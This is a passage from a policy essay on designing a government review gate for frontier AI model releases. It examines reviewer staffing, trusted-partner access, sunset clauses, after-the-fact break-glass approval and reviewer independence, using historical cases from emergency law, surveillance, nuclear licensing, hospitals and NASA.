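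Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger. The one-eighth comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. In 2025, the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models.

The British institute's size does not guarantee it access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share them. In September the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. Britain's AI minister confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's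 Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A gap that long would use up more than half of a 30-day review.

Outside testers often get less than a month anyway. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers once had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4, but that some now had only days with newer models. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. GPT-5.6 went from limited launch to general release in 13 days, although government testers may have had access before the limited launch.

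### A queue at the gate

Developers now release models so often that a 30-day review could run almost continuously. R&D World (2026), citing an unnamed tracker, gives a median of 49 days between a leading laboratory's frontier releases so far in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

If one team needs 30 days to review a model, it can handle a laboratory that submits one every 49 days, with 19 days to spare. But five developers have testing agreements with the American centre. If each submits at that rate, the centre receives 150 team-days of work every 49 days. Three teams can do only 147 team-days in that time, even with no days off, so the centre needs a fourth. With ten people per team, and IFP's estimate of about $350,000 a year per technical employee, four teams would cost about $14 million a year. That is nearly all of the centre's 2026 funding, before any spending on computing or new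 tests.

Developers are also likely to submit at about the same time, because they race to match each other's launches. If the centre can staff only two teams and all five developers submit on the same day, the teams will finish reviewing two models on day 30, two more on day 60 and the last on day 90. At the median pace, the fifth developer would have a newer model ready by day 49.

If attackers then black out the grid on day 12 and both teams spend three days checking an urgent claim, the first two reviews finish on day 33 and miss their deadline. The centre therefore needs a reserve team with no scheduled reviews. In a quiet year this team would look like waste, so its budget would be easy to cut.

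### When the deadline passes

If the default is release, as in the American AI Security Act, three of the five models in the queue would go on sale on day 30 without a completed review or a signed waiver. A government that wanted weaker oversight could understaff the centre, and a developer could benefit by submitting in a busy week or being slow to provide access.

A default of no release removes these incentives but creates a strong case for a waiver. The fifth developer would wait 90 days even though nobody had found a problem with its model, and it could fairly blame the government. If the model were also useful in an emergency, few ministers would defend the delay.

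Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government, so the emergency orders he proposes lapse if officials miss their deadlines. This makes sense for an order against a model that is already in use. At a release gate, the same rule would let a model through untested if the reviewer lacked the staff to finish on time.

A more careful rule would start the clock only when the reviewers had working access to the final model. If the core checks were complete on day 30, the developer could release the model while lesser tests continued. If a core check were unfinished, the reviewer would get one extension and would have to publish how many staff and days it had used, which would make a deliberate shortage visible. Under the FAS proposal, the research centres would test a model against the American framework's capability threshold and report that it exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it or is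 "undetermined". The director of the National Security Agency would then make the final decision. A release gate could, at the end of the extension, respond to an "undetermined" result by limiting access to vetted users, so that reviewers would not have to approve a model they had not finished testing.

These rules reduce the damage from a shortage of reviewers, but they don't supply more reviewers. Charging a fee for each submission would raise more money as the queue grew. Drug companies' fees already help pay for drug review. Rasser prefers money from Congress because fees could make the agency dependent on the companies it reviews, but Congress can cut that money.

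### Release to trusted partners

Limited access for vetted users can also meet an urgent need while the main review continues. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit software flaws, instead of releasing it to the public. R&D World reports that the partners used it to find more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical. These figures do not show how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own, but a general release would have given attackers the tool at the same time as defenders.

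In the grid case, the electricity companies' engineers could use the model through the developer's servers while everyone else waited. The review would then be narrower, because the reviewers would know who the users were and what they wanted to do. They could spend less time on whether the safeguards would stop a hostile member of the public, and more on the risks that the model might damage a control system while repairing it or that someone might steal an engineer's login. Three days might be enough to test these points on a simulated grid if the reviewers had already tested an earlier version of the model.

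This works only if the right users are on the list before the emergency. IFP found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect power grids, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. When Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, the White House objected. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. Each new partner also increases the risk of a leak.

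Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, wants a mandatory review that gives trusted defenders of critical infrastructure the first access. Under the current American framework, the government conducts its review before partners get access, so engineers could also be waiting for access during a blackout. The FAS proposal adds that the executive order sets no criteria for choosing partners, which could favour large, well-connected companies over small utilities with a greater need. It recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

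Some emergencies affect far more people than any list of trusted partners could include. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. PHP's maintainers could use a restricted model to write a fix for everyone, but each website's owner would still have to install it. The longer that took, the more pressure there would be to widen access to the model. A gate that allows trusted-partner release therefore needs a limit on the number of users and a fresh review before anyone raises that limit. Otherwise, officials could keep adding partners until the model was effectively on general release.

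## Do sunset clauses end emergency exceptions?

A sunset clause ends a power or exception on a set date unless someone renews it. It limits how long an emergency exception lasts, while a cap on the number of trusted partners limits how far the exception spreads. People who want to keep the exception have to make their case again, whereas without the clause, people who want it to end would have to persuade officials or legislators to act.

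Sunset clauses already appear in AI proposals. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes a discussion draft by two representatives from June 2026 that would have displaced state laws on AI model development. The ban on such laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. In July, the same representatives and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also limits state laws on AI but sets no expiry date for those limits.

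### What expires

A drafter must decide what the sunset date applies to. In the grid case, it could be the president's emergency declaration, the energy secretary's power to waive tests, or the waiver for one model. These can end at different times. President George W. Bush declared an emergency over Iraq in 2003, and President Obama ended the measures that relied on it in 2014. Yet presidents have kept renewing the emergency itself, most recently in May 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

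Permissions can also outlast the power to grant them. The Protect America Act of 2007 let US officials authorise surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The Act expired in February 2008, but each authorisation could run for up to a year, so some continued for months afterwards. A release-gate statute with the same gap would let an official sign a one-year waiver on the last day of a 30-day emergency. To prevent this, the statute should make every waiver expire no later than the emergency declaration it relies on.

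### Renewal by notice

Before 1976, American national emergencies had no automatic end date. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. The National Emergencies Act ended all four and made each new emergency lapse after one year unless the president issues a notice to continue it.

Presidents routinely issue these notices. The Brennan Center lists 91 emergencies declared between November 1979 and June 2026. Presidents had renewed 44 within the previous year, and 24 of those were more than 11 years old. Presidents had revoked another 32, sometimes because a new declaration replaced the old one, and Congress had ended one. Only five appear to have lapsed because nobody renewed them. The list shows no renewals for the remaining nine, all declared since February 2024.

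Presidents no longer wanted some of the five emergencies that lapsed. The 2009 swine flu emergency ran out after the pandemic was over, and a newer declaration had already replaced the lapsed one about Russian uranium. Missing a renewal deadline may not matter much. President Obama renewed an emergency over Iran two months early in January 2017, so it technically lapsed in January 2018, but President Trump issued a notice continuing it that March.

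Congress was supposed to provide a second check. The Act requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. The 1979 Iran emergency should have come up nearly 80 times by early 2019, but until then neither house had voted on ending any emergency. In March 2025, to avoid a forced vote on the emergencies behind some of Trump's tariffs, the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session did not count as calendar days for the Act's deadlines. Congress has ended only one emergency, the one for COVID-19, in April 2023, a month before President Biden planned to end it.

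The record shows that an annual expiry date does little to end an emergency power when the official who holds the power can renew it alone, without new evidence. Many of these renewals may still have been justified, because most of the emergencies provide the legal basis for sanctions, and a government may have good reason to keep sanctions on a hostile state for decades.

### Renewal by vote

Sunset clauses have had more effect where the people using the powers needed others to vote for renewal. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The other two covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress repeatedly renewed these, along with a 2004 surveillance power covering suspected terrorists who act alone.

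In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using the business-records provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The next expiry date, in June 2015, gave critics a deadline to bargain over, and Congress banned the bulk collection when it renewed the powers. All three lapsed in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of another renewal, Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never agreed on a final text. The government could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

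Canada's 2001 anti-terrorism law allowed preventive arrest and compulsory questioning of witnesses, but both powers were due to expire after five years. In February 2007 a minority government asked to extend them. The House of Commons refused by 159 votes to 124, and the powers expired. Officials had hardly used them, which probably made refusal easier. Parliament restored both in 2013.

Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 had a two-year limit and required a House of Commons vote every six months. The Commons voted to keep the Act's temporary powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Ministers dropped some powers early, and most of the rest expired on time in March 2022. Ministers had imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law, so the expiry left their main lockdown powers in place.

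France declared a state of emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015. The government could keep the emergency in force on its own for only 12 days. Any extension needed a law, and parliament extended it six times. On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and the National Assembly soon approved another extension by 489 votes to 26. The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but a law passed in October had put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. The October law had a sunset clause for the end of 2020, but parliament extended the deadline and then made the powers permanent in 2021.

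The French and American cases suggest that an emergency exception to a release gate could expire on schedule and still leave the gate weaker. If reviewers used a three-day review throughout a six-month emergency, developers would argue that it had worked well enough to become the normal review.

These are selected cases, and broader studies have mostly not tested whether expiry dates help. *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, but it did not isolate the effect of expiry dates.

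### Ackerman's rising majority

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed making emergency powers progressively harder to renew. He was writing about detention without the usual evidence after a terrorist attack. The president could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months, and each later extension would last two months. The first of these extensions would need 60% of the vote, the next 70%, and every one after that 80%. If every period lasted two months, a year of emergency powers would take six votes, three of them requiring 80%. Ackerman wrote in *The American Prospect* that he had no stake in the exact details.

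Ackerman cites Israel as a warning. It had been under an official state of emergency since its creation, and a simple majority could renew the emergency every year. In the Roman Republic, by contrast, a dictator served for at most six months, and his term could not be renewed. About 90 men held the office over three centuries, and none broke that rule. Ackerman considers the Roman system unsuitable for modern governments because they would have to replace an experienced leader in the middle of a crisis.

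He expected the rising threshold to change behaviour before it ended an emergency. A president who would soon need the opposition's votes would use the powers more carefully. Legislators afraid of looking weak could support the first extension and oppose a later one. The opposition would also control the oversight committees and see all the documents, so its votes would be informed. Once an emergency lapsed, the threshold for a new one would fall in steps, so a government could not immediately start again with a simple majority.

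If every member voted, the thresholds would be 261, 305 and 348 votes in the US House and 60, 70 and 80 in the Senate.

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. If politicians exploit public panic as readily as Ackerman fears, they have little apparent reason to adopt a rule that restrains them, or to keep it during a panic. If the escalator were written into an ordinary US statute, Congress could repeal it with another. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, called the proposal brave but were not persuaded. Ackerman acknowledged that officials might use a ready-made emergency procedure for lesser crises.

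The French extension after Nice won 95% of the votes cast for or against, and the two British measures won 93% and 86%. All three would have passed at 80%, Ackerman's highest threshold. He thought modern societies were too divided to sustain that much support for long unless attackers kept striking. These figures do not refute him, since the opposition might have bargained harder if its votes had been decisive, but they suggest that his rule would restrain a government least when people are most afraid.

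The rule might still suit a release gate, because a failed vote would restore the normal review. But a minority could then withdraw a model that was helping to keep the power on.

### The FRONTIER Act's clock

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act limits a provisional order to 45 days and each final order to 90, instead of requiring rising majorities. To keep a restriction in place for a year, the commerce secretary must follow the provisional order with four final orders, each with its own finding, because three would bring the total to only 315 days.

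A national emergency lasts a year without renewal, and one notice extends it for a second year. Two years of restrictions under the FRONTIER Act would take eight final orders, and for each order the secretary must apply any relevant test methods the department has published. This makes renewal more demanding, but the same secretary makes every finding, and the Act doesn't require anyone else to agree.

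These limits apply to restrictions. Suppose Congress set the same time limits for waivers, and the energy secretary granted a provisional waiver on day 12 of the grid review. The waiver would run until day 57, although the reviewers needed only 18 more days to finish their tests. Because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, the model could be in use for 45 days before anyone made a full finding. Four final waivers could then keep it in use, still unreviewed, for more than a year.

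A waiver should last only as long as the missing tests are expected to take, which is 18 days in this case, and end immediately if the model fails any of them. To extend it, the energy secretary would have to show that the emergency continued and explain why the tests were unfinished. The statute would also need to ban repeat waivers unless the facts are materially different, as the FRONTIER Act does for provisional orders. Otherwise, nine consecutive 45-day waivers could cover a year without a full finding.

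### Releases that cannot end

A sunset clause works only if ending the permission also ends the release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off on the expiry date, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with a copy can keep running it.

Suppose an unreviewed model has a one in 10,000 chance each day of enabling a serious attack. Over a 30-day waiver, the total risk is about 0.3%. If the developer publishes the weights during those 30 days, the model remains available after the waiver expires, and the risk over three years is about 10%. The real daily risk might fall as defenders fix the flaws the model can exploit, or rise as users learn to remove its safeguards, but in either case the 30-day limit no longer caps the exposure.

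The FRONTIER Act addresses copies by extending an order to modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so a stranger who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

Even with a hosted model, the attack code it has already written remains after access ends. A rival may also have collected enough of the model's answers to train a similar one. Limits on the number of users and on how much each can extract would reduce this second problem, but they have to be in place from the first day of the waiver.

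Dependence makes a model hard to withdraw even when the developer can switch it off. Over several months, a grid operator might retrain its staff around the model and retire its older software. When the waiver came up for renewal, the operator could truthfully warn that losing the model might cause another blackout. The waiver itself would have created the reason to extend it. Justice Robert Jackson described a similar risk in 1952 when he wrote that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies", a line that *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes in arguing for tighter limits on presidents. The operator should therefore have to keep its old system working and, before any renewal, show in a drill that it can run the grid without the model.

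Whether a sunset clause can govern a release therefore depends on who can end access and what remains afterwards.

| Type of release | Who can end access | What remains | Can a sunset clause govern it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, for a short list of vetted users | Developer | Some outputs and some dependence | Yes, with limits on use and a tested fallback |
| Hosted, for the public | Developer | Many outputs, possible imitations and wide dependence | Partly |
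| Installed on a customer's computers | Customer, or developer if it controls the hardware | The same, plus any stolen or undeleted copy | Only if someone can verify deletion |
| Published weights | Nobody | The whole model | No |

An emergency waiver should therefore never cover publishing weights. Permission to publish is permanent in practice, so it should require the full review. This rule creates a problem in the grid case, because a blackout may also cut the internet connection that engineers need to reach a hosted model. The developer could prepare by installing the model at a few control centres, on sealed computers that erase it when the waiver expires.

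## Can a release come first and the review afterwards?

Most of the exceptions described so far require permission before anyone uses the model. A break-glass procedure lets someone act first and defend the decision later. European police can already do this with some AI systems under Article 46 of the EU AI Act.

A complete procedure needs a narrow trigger, such as a confirmed blackout, and a named person who may act on it. The system logs the action automatically, so that nobody can forget to record it or change the record later, and the person notifies the reviewer at once. The reviewer must decide by a deadline whether the facts met the trigger. If they did not, a consequence must follow, such as an order to stop or a fine. Reactor operators, American intelligence agencies and hospitals use versions of this procedure.

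### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, adopted its break-glass rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), in 1983. A reactor's licence contains technical specifications, which are detailed requirements on matters such as pressure limits and the readiness of safety pumps. The rule lets operators depart from the licence in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect public health and safety and can see no adequate way to do so within the licence.

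Suppose a reactor is losing cooling water, and the only pump that could replace the water is one the licence requires operators to keep in reserve. The senior operator on shift, who is federally licensed to direct the control room, can approve using the pump under 50.54(x). *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), then requires the plant to notify the commission within an hour. During the event, the plant must also report any worsening, whether its response is working, and any plant behaviour it does not understand, and it must keep a line open if the commission asks. A written report follows later. If the facts did not meet the conditions in 50.54(x), using the pump was an ordinary breach of the licence, and the commission can penalise it.

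Who decides matters because a senior operator knows the plant and could lose a personal licence. But the rule sets only a minimum rank. An industry template had also required the plant's emergency director to get a senior operator's approval, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explained that the rule does not require this. A more senior manager without an operator's licence can decide alone, so authority can pass to someone who knows the reactor less well than a senior operator but is more aware of what a shutdown costs.

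The commission posts each event notification separately, but the notification rule does not require it to publish a yearly total of these departures. That makes it hard to tell how often operators use the exception or how often the commission later disagrees with them.

The case for trusting operators here is that they break the licence for the same purpose it serves, preventing a radiation accident. A separate clause in the eCFR covers national security emergencies that Congress or the president has established, when operators may break the licence for a different purpose. An emergency AI release is closer to that clause, because grid operators would use an unreviewed model to restore power and accept some of the risk that the gate exists to prevent.

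### Emergency surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires the US government to get a court order before it wiretaps someone inside the country to gather foreign intelligence. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the wiretap first. According to the statute's text as reproduced on CustomsMobile, the attorney general must reasonably determine that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. The attorney general, or a deputy acting for them, must also tell a judge at the time.

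If the attorney general authorises a wiretap on Monday morning, the government must apply to the court as soon as it can, and no later than the following Monday. If the judge refuses, the government must stop listening. It cannot use what it heard as evidence, and it generally cannot use or share information about Americans in any other way unless that information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

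Attorney General John Ashcroft told a Senate committee in March 2003 that he had signed more than 170 emergency authorisations under this procedure since the attacks of September 2001, over three times as many as his predecessors had signed in the previous 23 years. Congress has also extended the deadline, from 24 hours in the original Act to 72 hours in December 2001 and seven days in 2008.

The court rejected only 11 of about 33,900 surveillance applications of all kinds from 1979 to 2012. That number understates its influence, because officials often change or withdraw an application when the court raises concerns. The court's presiding judge reported that about 24% of applications over three months in 2013 changed substantially after submission.

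In October 2001, President George W. Bush bypassed this procedure by authorising the National Security Agency to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without court orders when it suspected a link to al-Qaeda. The public learned of the programme from The New York Times in December 2005.

Officials gave several reasons for not using the emergency procedure. Alberto Gonzales, then attorney general, said it was too slow, because lawyers at the agency and the Justice Department, and then Gonzales himself, had to agree that each case met the Act's standard before a wiretap could begin. Michael Hayden, who had run the agency, said the programme let wiretaps begin sooner than the court did, and on a somewhat lower standard. The administration also argued that the president had constitutional authority as commander in chief, and that Congress had approved such surveillance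 when it authorised military force after the attacks. Under the Act, however, its own procedures were the exclusive means of conducting it.

The complaint about speed was partly justified in October 2001, when the deadline was 24 hours and the agency wanted to follow many suspects at once. But the programme continued for years after Congress had tripled the deadline. According to Hayden, the emergency procedure postponed the judge's decision but kept the standard of evidence, and the administration wanted a lower standard. For anyone designing a release gate, this is more troubling than the complaint about speed. In the grid case, a break-glass procedure would help an official who had good evidence and no time, but an official with weak evidence would still have a reason to avoid it.

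The consequences were mild. A deliberate violation of the Act can bring up to five years in prison, but the government prosecuted nobody for authorising the programme. In 2008, Congress protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with it.

### Hospital records

Hospitals restrict who may open a patient's record, but many systems let staff override the restriction because a doctor treating an unconscious stranger may need the record immediately. UT Southwestern's *Epic privacy features expand; self-audit tool to undergo maintenance*, a notice from a medical centre in Texas, describes how this works when staff open a colleague's medical record. A pop-up prompts them for a reason and a password. It serves only as a deterrent and does not block anyone.

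Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital system and found that staff used such exceptions routinely. In one month, staff used them to open the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients. The logs recorded more than 295,000 uses that month, by 43% of the system's 12,258 users. At one minute per use, auditing them all would take about 4,900 hours, or a month of full-time work for roughly 31 people.

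Nearly all this traffic went through an everyday exception called "actualization", which a large share of the staff could use. Far fewer people could use the separate emergency override, and University of Waterloo's *My Notes*, a reader's summary of the study, says it was used too rarely to analyse. The summary also says that staff wrote their own reason for only 8% of actualizations and otherwise picked one from a menu. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because there were so many entries and the reasons were uninformative.

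Australia's national health record shows that rare use does not guarantee a proper review either. Patients can lock their records, and providers can override the lock for up to five days to deal with a serious threat. The government's auditor, the ANAO, found that monthly use of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, only about 0.1% of all access. In 92% of cases, the patient had set no lock to override. The agency that runs the system asked providers to explain each use, but some never replied and others gave answers that suggested a possible breach. It had referred none of these cases to the privacy regulator.

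Use of the override kept growing. OAIC's 2024 assessment, *My Health Record Emergency Access*, found that providers used it 6,557 times in 2022, or about 546 times a month. The regulator surveyed clinics and pharmacies that had all used the override that year, yet 65% of those that answered the question said they had not used it. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Misuse may still be uncommon, since only 5% gave no lawful reason for using the override. But an organisation that does not know it used the override cannot tell whether the use was proper.

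In Australia, the log and the notice worked automatically, but the review mostly failed because it depended on people who had other work. An AI gate would need staff whose job is to investigate each use of the emergency exception, and a limit on how many people can trigger it. Hospitals can also create too many exceptions by locking too many records. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* recommends removing blanket locks on hospital employees' records and keeping locks only for employees who ask for them. Developers would similarly learn to treat a release gate's emergency exception as routine if the gate covered many harmless models.

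### When later review deters misuse

A later review discourages misuse only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

*p* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of an adverse review that leads to a penalty, *L* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the actor gains by going ahead.

Suppose a developer would gain $40 million by launching during a blackout, knowing that its model will not help restore power. If the penalty is $100 million, the developer should expect to profit from launching unless its chance of paying the penalty is at least 40%. That chance may be harder to reach than it seems, because the reviewer must examine the case and find the misuse, and then someone must collect the fine. If each of these three steps succeeds 70% of the time, the developer has only about a 34% chance of paying, so the expected penalty is less than the gain.

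Raising the fine would help, but so would taking away the gain. Surveillance law does this when it bars the government from using what it heard. If the developer also had to give up its $40 million after an adverse review, and the chance of such a review were 30%, it would expect to keep $28 million and pay $30 million in fines, for an expected loss of $2 million.

Prompt detection can deter people even without an immediate penalty. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom a monitoring system had caught opening records without permission. About half received an email warning that night. Of those, 2% did it again during the seven-month trial, compared with 40% of the others, and the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended. One of the researchers worked for Protenus, which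 sells this kind of monitoring. The employees also had little to gain, and nearly all the repeat violations involved the same patient as before, so an email would probably not deter a company with $40 million at stake.

The condition fails when the actor expects a pardon. In the example with a 50% chance of an adverse review, a 60% chance that the president or Congress would cancel the penalty cuts the expected penalty from $50 million to $20 million, so the developer launches. Congress gave telephone companies immunity in 2008, so others who help the government in the future have reason to expect similar treatment.

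An actor who expects success may also ignore the review. If the power comes back that evening, few reviewers will want to punish the company that restored it. If that lowers the chance of a $100 million penalty to 10%, the expected cost is only $10 million. The rule should therefore require reviewers to judge the decision by what the actor knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. This also protects an official who had good reasons to act but was unlucky.

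Penalties after a release can't adequately deter catastrophic risks, because nobody can pay for a catastrophe. If a company worth $5 billion releases a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing $50 billion in damage, the expected harm is $500 million. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $50 million. A gain of $60 million would make the release worthwhile for the company, even though it would be a very bad deal for everyone else. An official who believes that waiting will lose a war is just as hard to deter, because a prison sentence seems minor compared with defeat.

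### Which AI releases could wait for review

A break-glass procedure suits a power to tighten restrictions. An engineer who sees a model helping with an attack should be able to switch it off at once and explain later, since users would lose only a few hours of service if the engineer were wrong. For a power to loosen restrictions, the rule must limit the harm that could occur before the reviewer decides, because the threat of a penalty may not deter the people involved.

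A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but nobody can recall published weights. A copy on a customer's computers takes longer to stop, unless it shuts down when it doesn't receive a new permission signal each hour. Switching off a hosted model prevents new work but doesn't undo what the model has already done. If it was acting as an agent, carrying out tasks on other computers by itself, any passwords it changed will stay changed and any programs it installed will still be there.

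The number of users matters as much as how quickly the model can be shut down. If a model needs ten minutes to write working attack code, one user could get 36 pieces in the six hours before a shutdown. Forty engineers could get 1,440, and a million members of the public could get 36 million. Most users would never try. Limiting the release to forty vetted engineers would also let reviewers read every request.

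A containment condition would have to keep the model on servers the developer controls and limit its use to a short list of vetted people. Every session should go to a log that the reviewer can read immediately and the developer cannot edit. For work on a live grid, an engineer should approve each command, and any passwords given to the model should expire within hours. The developer must also have shown in a recent drill that it can shut off access within an hour.

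A model should not qualify for the exception until it has passed its core checks for help with biological or chemical weapons. Before then, a single answer could do permanent harm, even if the user is on the list and the log is perfect.

In the grid case, the electricity regulator might confirm the blackout at 2 pm on day 12, with the weapons checks already complete. A release officer at the developer, who holds a personal licence much like a reactor operator's, would then give forty engineers access. The system would notify the reviewer automatically, and one of the reviewer's staff would start reading the sessions that afternoon. The reviewer would have until 2 pm on day 15 to decide whether the facts met the trigger and whether the limits are working. If it decided against the release or made no decision, access would end. A default of no release is easier to defend here than at the main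 gate, because the engineers would already have had three days of help.

The statute should also cap how often a developer can use the exception. After two uses in a year, for example, further emergency releases could require approval in advance. Without a cap, the exception could become as routine as it did in the Norwegian hospitals.

A president could still ignore the procedure, as Bush did in 2001. But he needed the telephone companies' cooperation, and an emergency AI release would need the developer to turn on access. The law could make the developer liable for giving access without a log entry and a notice, even if an official had asked for it. A developer that expected Congress to forgive it later might still give access.

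## Who can hold a veto under crisis pressure?

A developer that faces penalties for switching on an unlogged model has a reason to refuse, even if a president asks. Most gates, though, give the veto to a reviewer. In the grid case, the reviewer must still be able to refuse on the evening of day 12, when the power is out and the energy secretary is on the phone.

### What makes a reviewer independent

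Independence has several parts, and a reviewer can have some without the others:

- **Appointment:** the people who want the release cannot choose the reviewer alone.
- **Dismissal:** they cannot remove the reviewer for an unwelcome answer.
- **Budget:** they do not control the reviewer's money.
- **Evidence:** the reviewer tests the model itself and does not rely on the developer's summary.
- **Publication:** the reviewer must publish its findings, so nobody can bury them.
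- **Effect:** a refusal stops the release without anyone else's consent.

The last condition separates a veto from advice. A reviewer has a veto if the model stays unreleased when the reviewer refuses and everyone else does nothing. If the release would still go ahead, the reviewer is only an adviser, like the outside experts the FDA consults.

A veto is worth little if the president can dismiss the reviewer holding it, because the reviewer may then get to refuse only once. The reviewer also needs its own evidence, or it has no good grounds for refusing.

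### A vaccine trial, a rocket range and the space shuttle

On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca stopped vaccinating trial volunteers worldwide after a British participant developed symptoms of spinal inflammation. The British trial resumed on 12 September, but the American trial did not resume until 23 October, 47 days after the pause began.

A safety board independent of AstraZeneca reviewed the data from the American trial, but it could only make recommendations. The FDA also reviewed the trial, and it had a veto. It put the trial on clinical hold, an order that stops a company from giving its product to volunteers until the agency lifts it.

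The government had promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion and expected 300 million doses, and the White House was pressing for a vaccine before the election. The FDA could still refuse to let the trial resume, and it kept the trial closed until it had reviewed the case and was satisfied. But Pfizer and Moderna were further ahead, so the hold did not threaten the White House's best chance of an early vaccine. British reviewers were satisfied within a week, so the American hold may have been longer than necessary.

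The safety board's advice mattered again in March 2021, after AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective in the American trial. The board complained to the company and to government health officials that the figure might rest on outdated data. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the complaint public within hours, and AstraZeneca soon issued a revised figure of 76%. The board had access to the evidence, but the institute chose to publish the complaint and could have kept it private, so a reviewer needs its own duty to publish.

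Range safety officers have a much more direct veto. At American military launch sites, they work for the range, not for the company or agency that owns the rocket. Before a flight, they set limits on where the rocket may go. If it crosses them and endangers people below, an officer can detonate charges on board without asking the mission's managers. In September 2021, Firefly Aerospace's first Alpha rocket lost an engine, then tumbled out of control, and range safety staff at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California destroyed it about two and a half minutes after launch.

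A range safety officer's veto, the power to destroy a rocket in flight, works under pressure because the criteria are measurable, the officer answers to a separate organisation, and the destruct equipment is already on the rocket. An AI gate could copy this arrangement for an emergency shutdown, or for a core check with a fixed pass mark. The arrangement is harder to copy for judging whether safeguards are good enough, because reviewers can't measure that as precisely as a rocket's position.

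NASA tried to create an independent reviewer for its engineering decisions after the space shuttle Columbia accident. Foam from the fuel tank hit the shuttle's wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had wanted images of the wing, but managers did not try to get them. The board that investigated the accident recommended a technical authority that would control safety requirements and all waivers of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs.

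NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer and then reorganised it. The later system gave engineering, safety and medical officials chains of command separate from the programme managers, so that a disagreement could reach the head of the agency.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that further delay would put pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

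The safe return does not show that Griffin was right, because even a risky flight usually succeeds. The review did not meet the third condition for a check that held, because NASA did not follow its result. It did leave two named objections on record, which was much better than how NASA treated the engineers' concerns in 2003. NASA had given its technical experts a separate voice but left the final decision with an administrator who was also responsible for the schedule.

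### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

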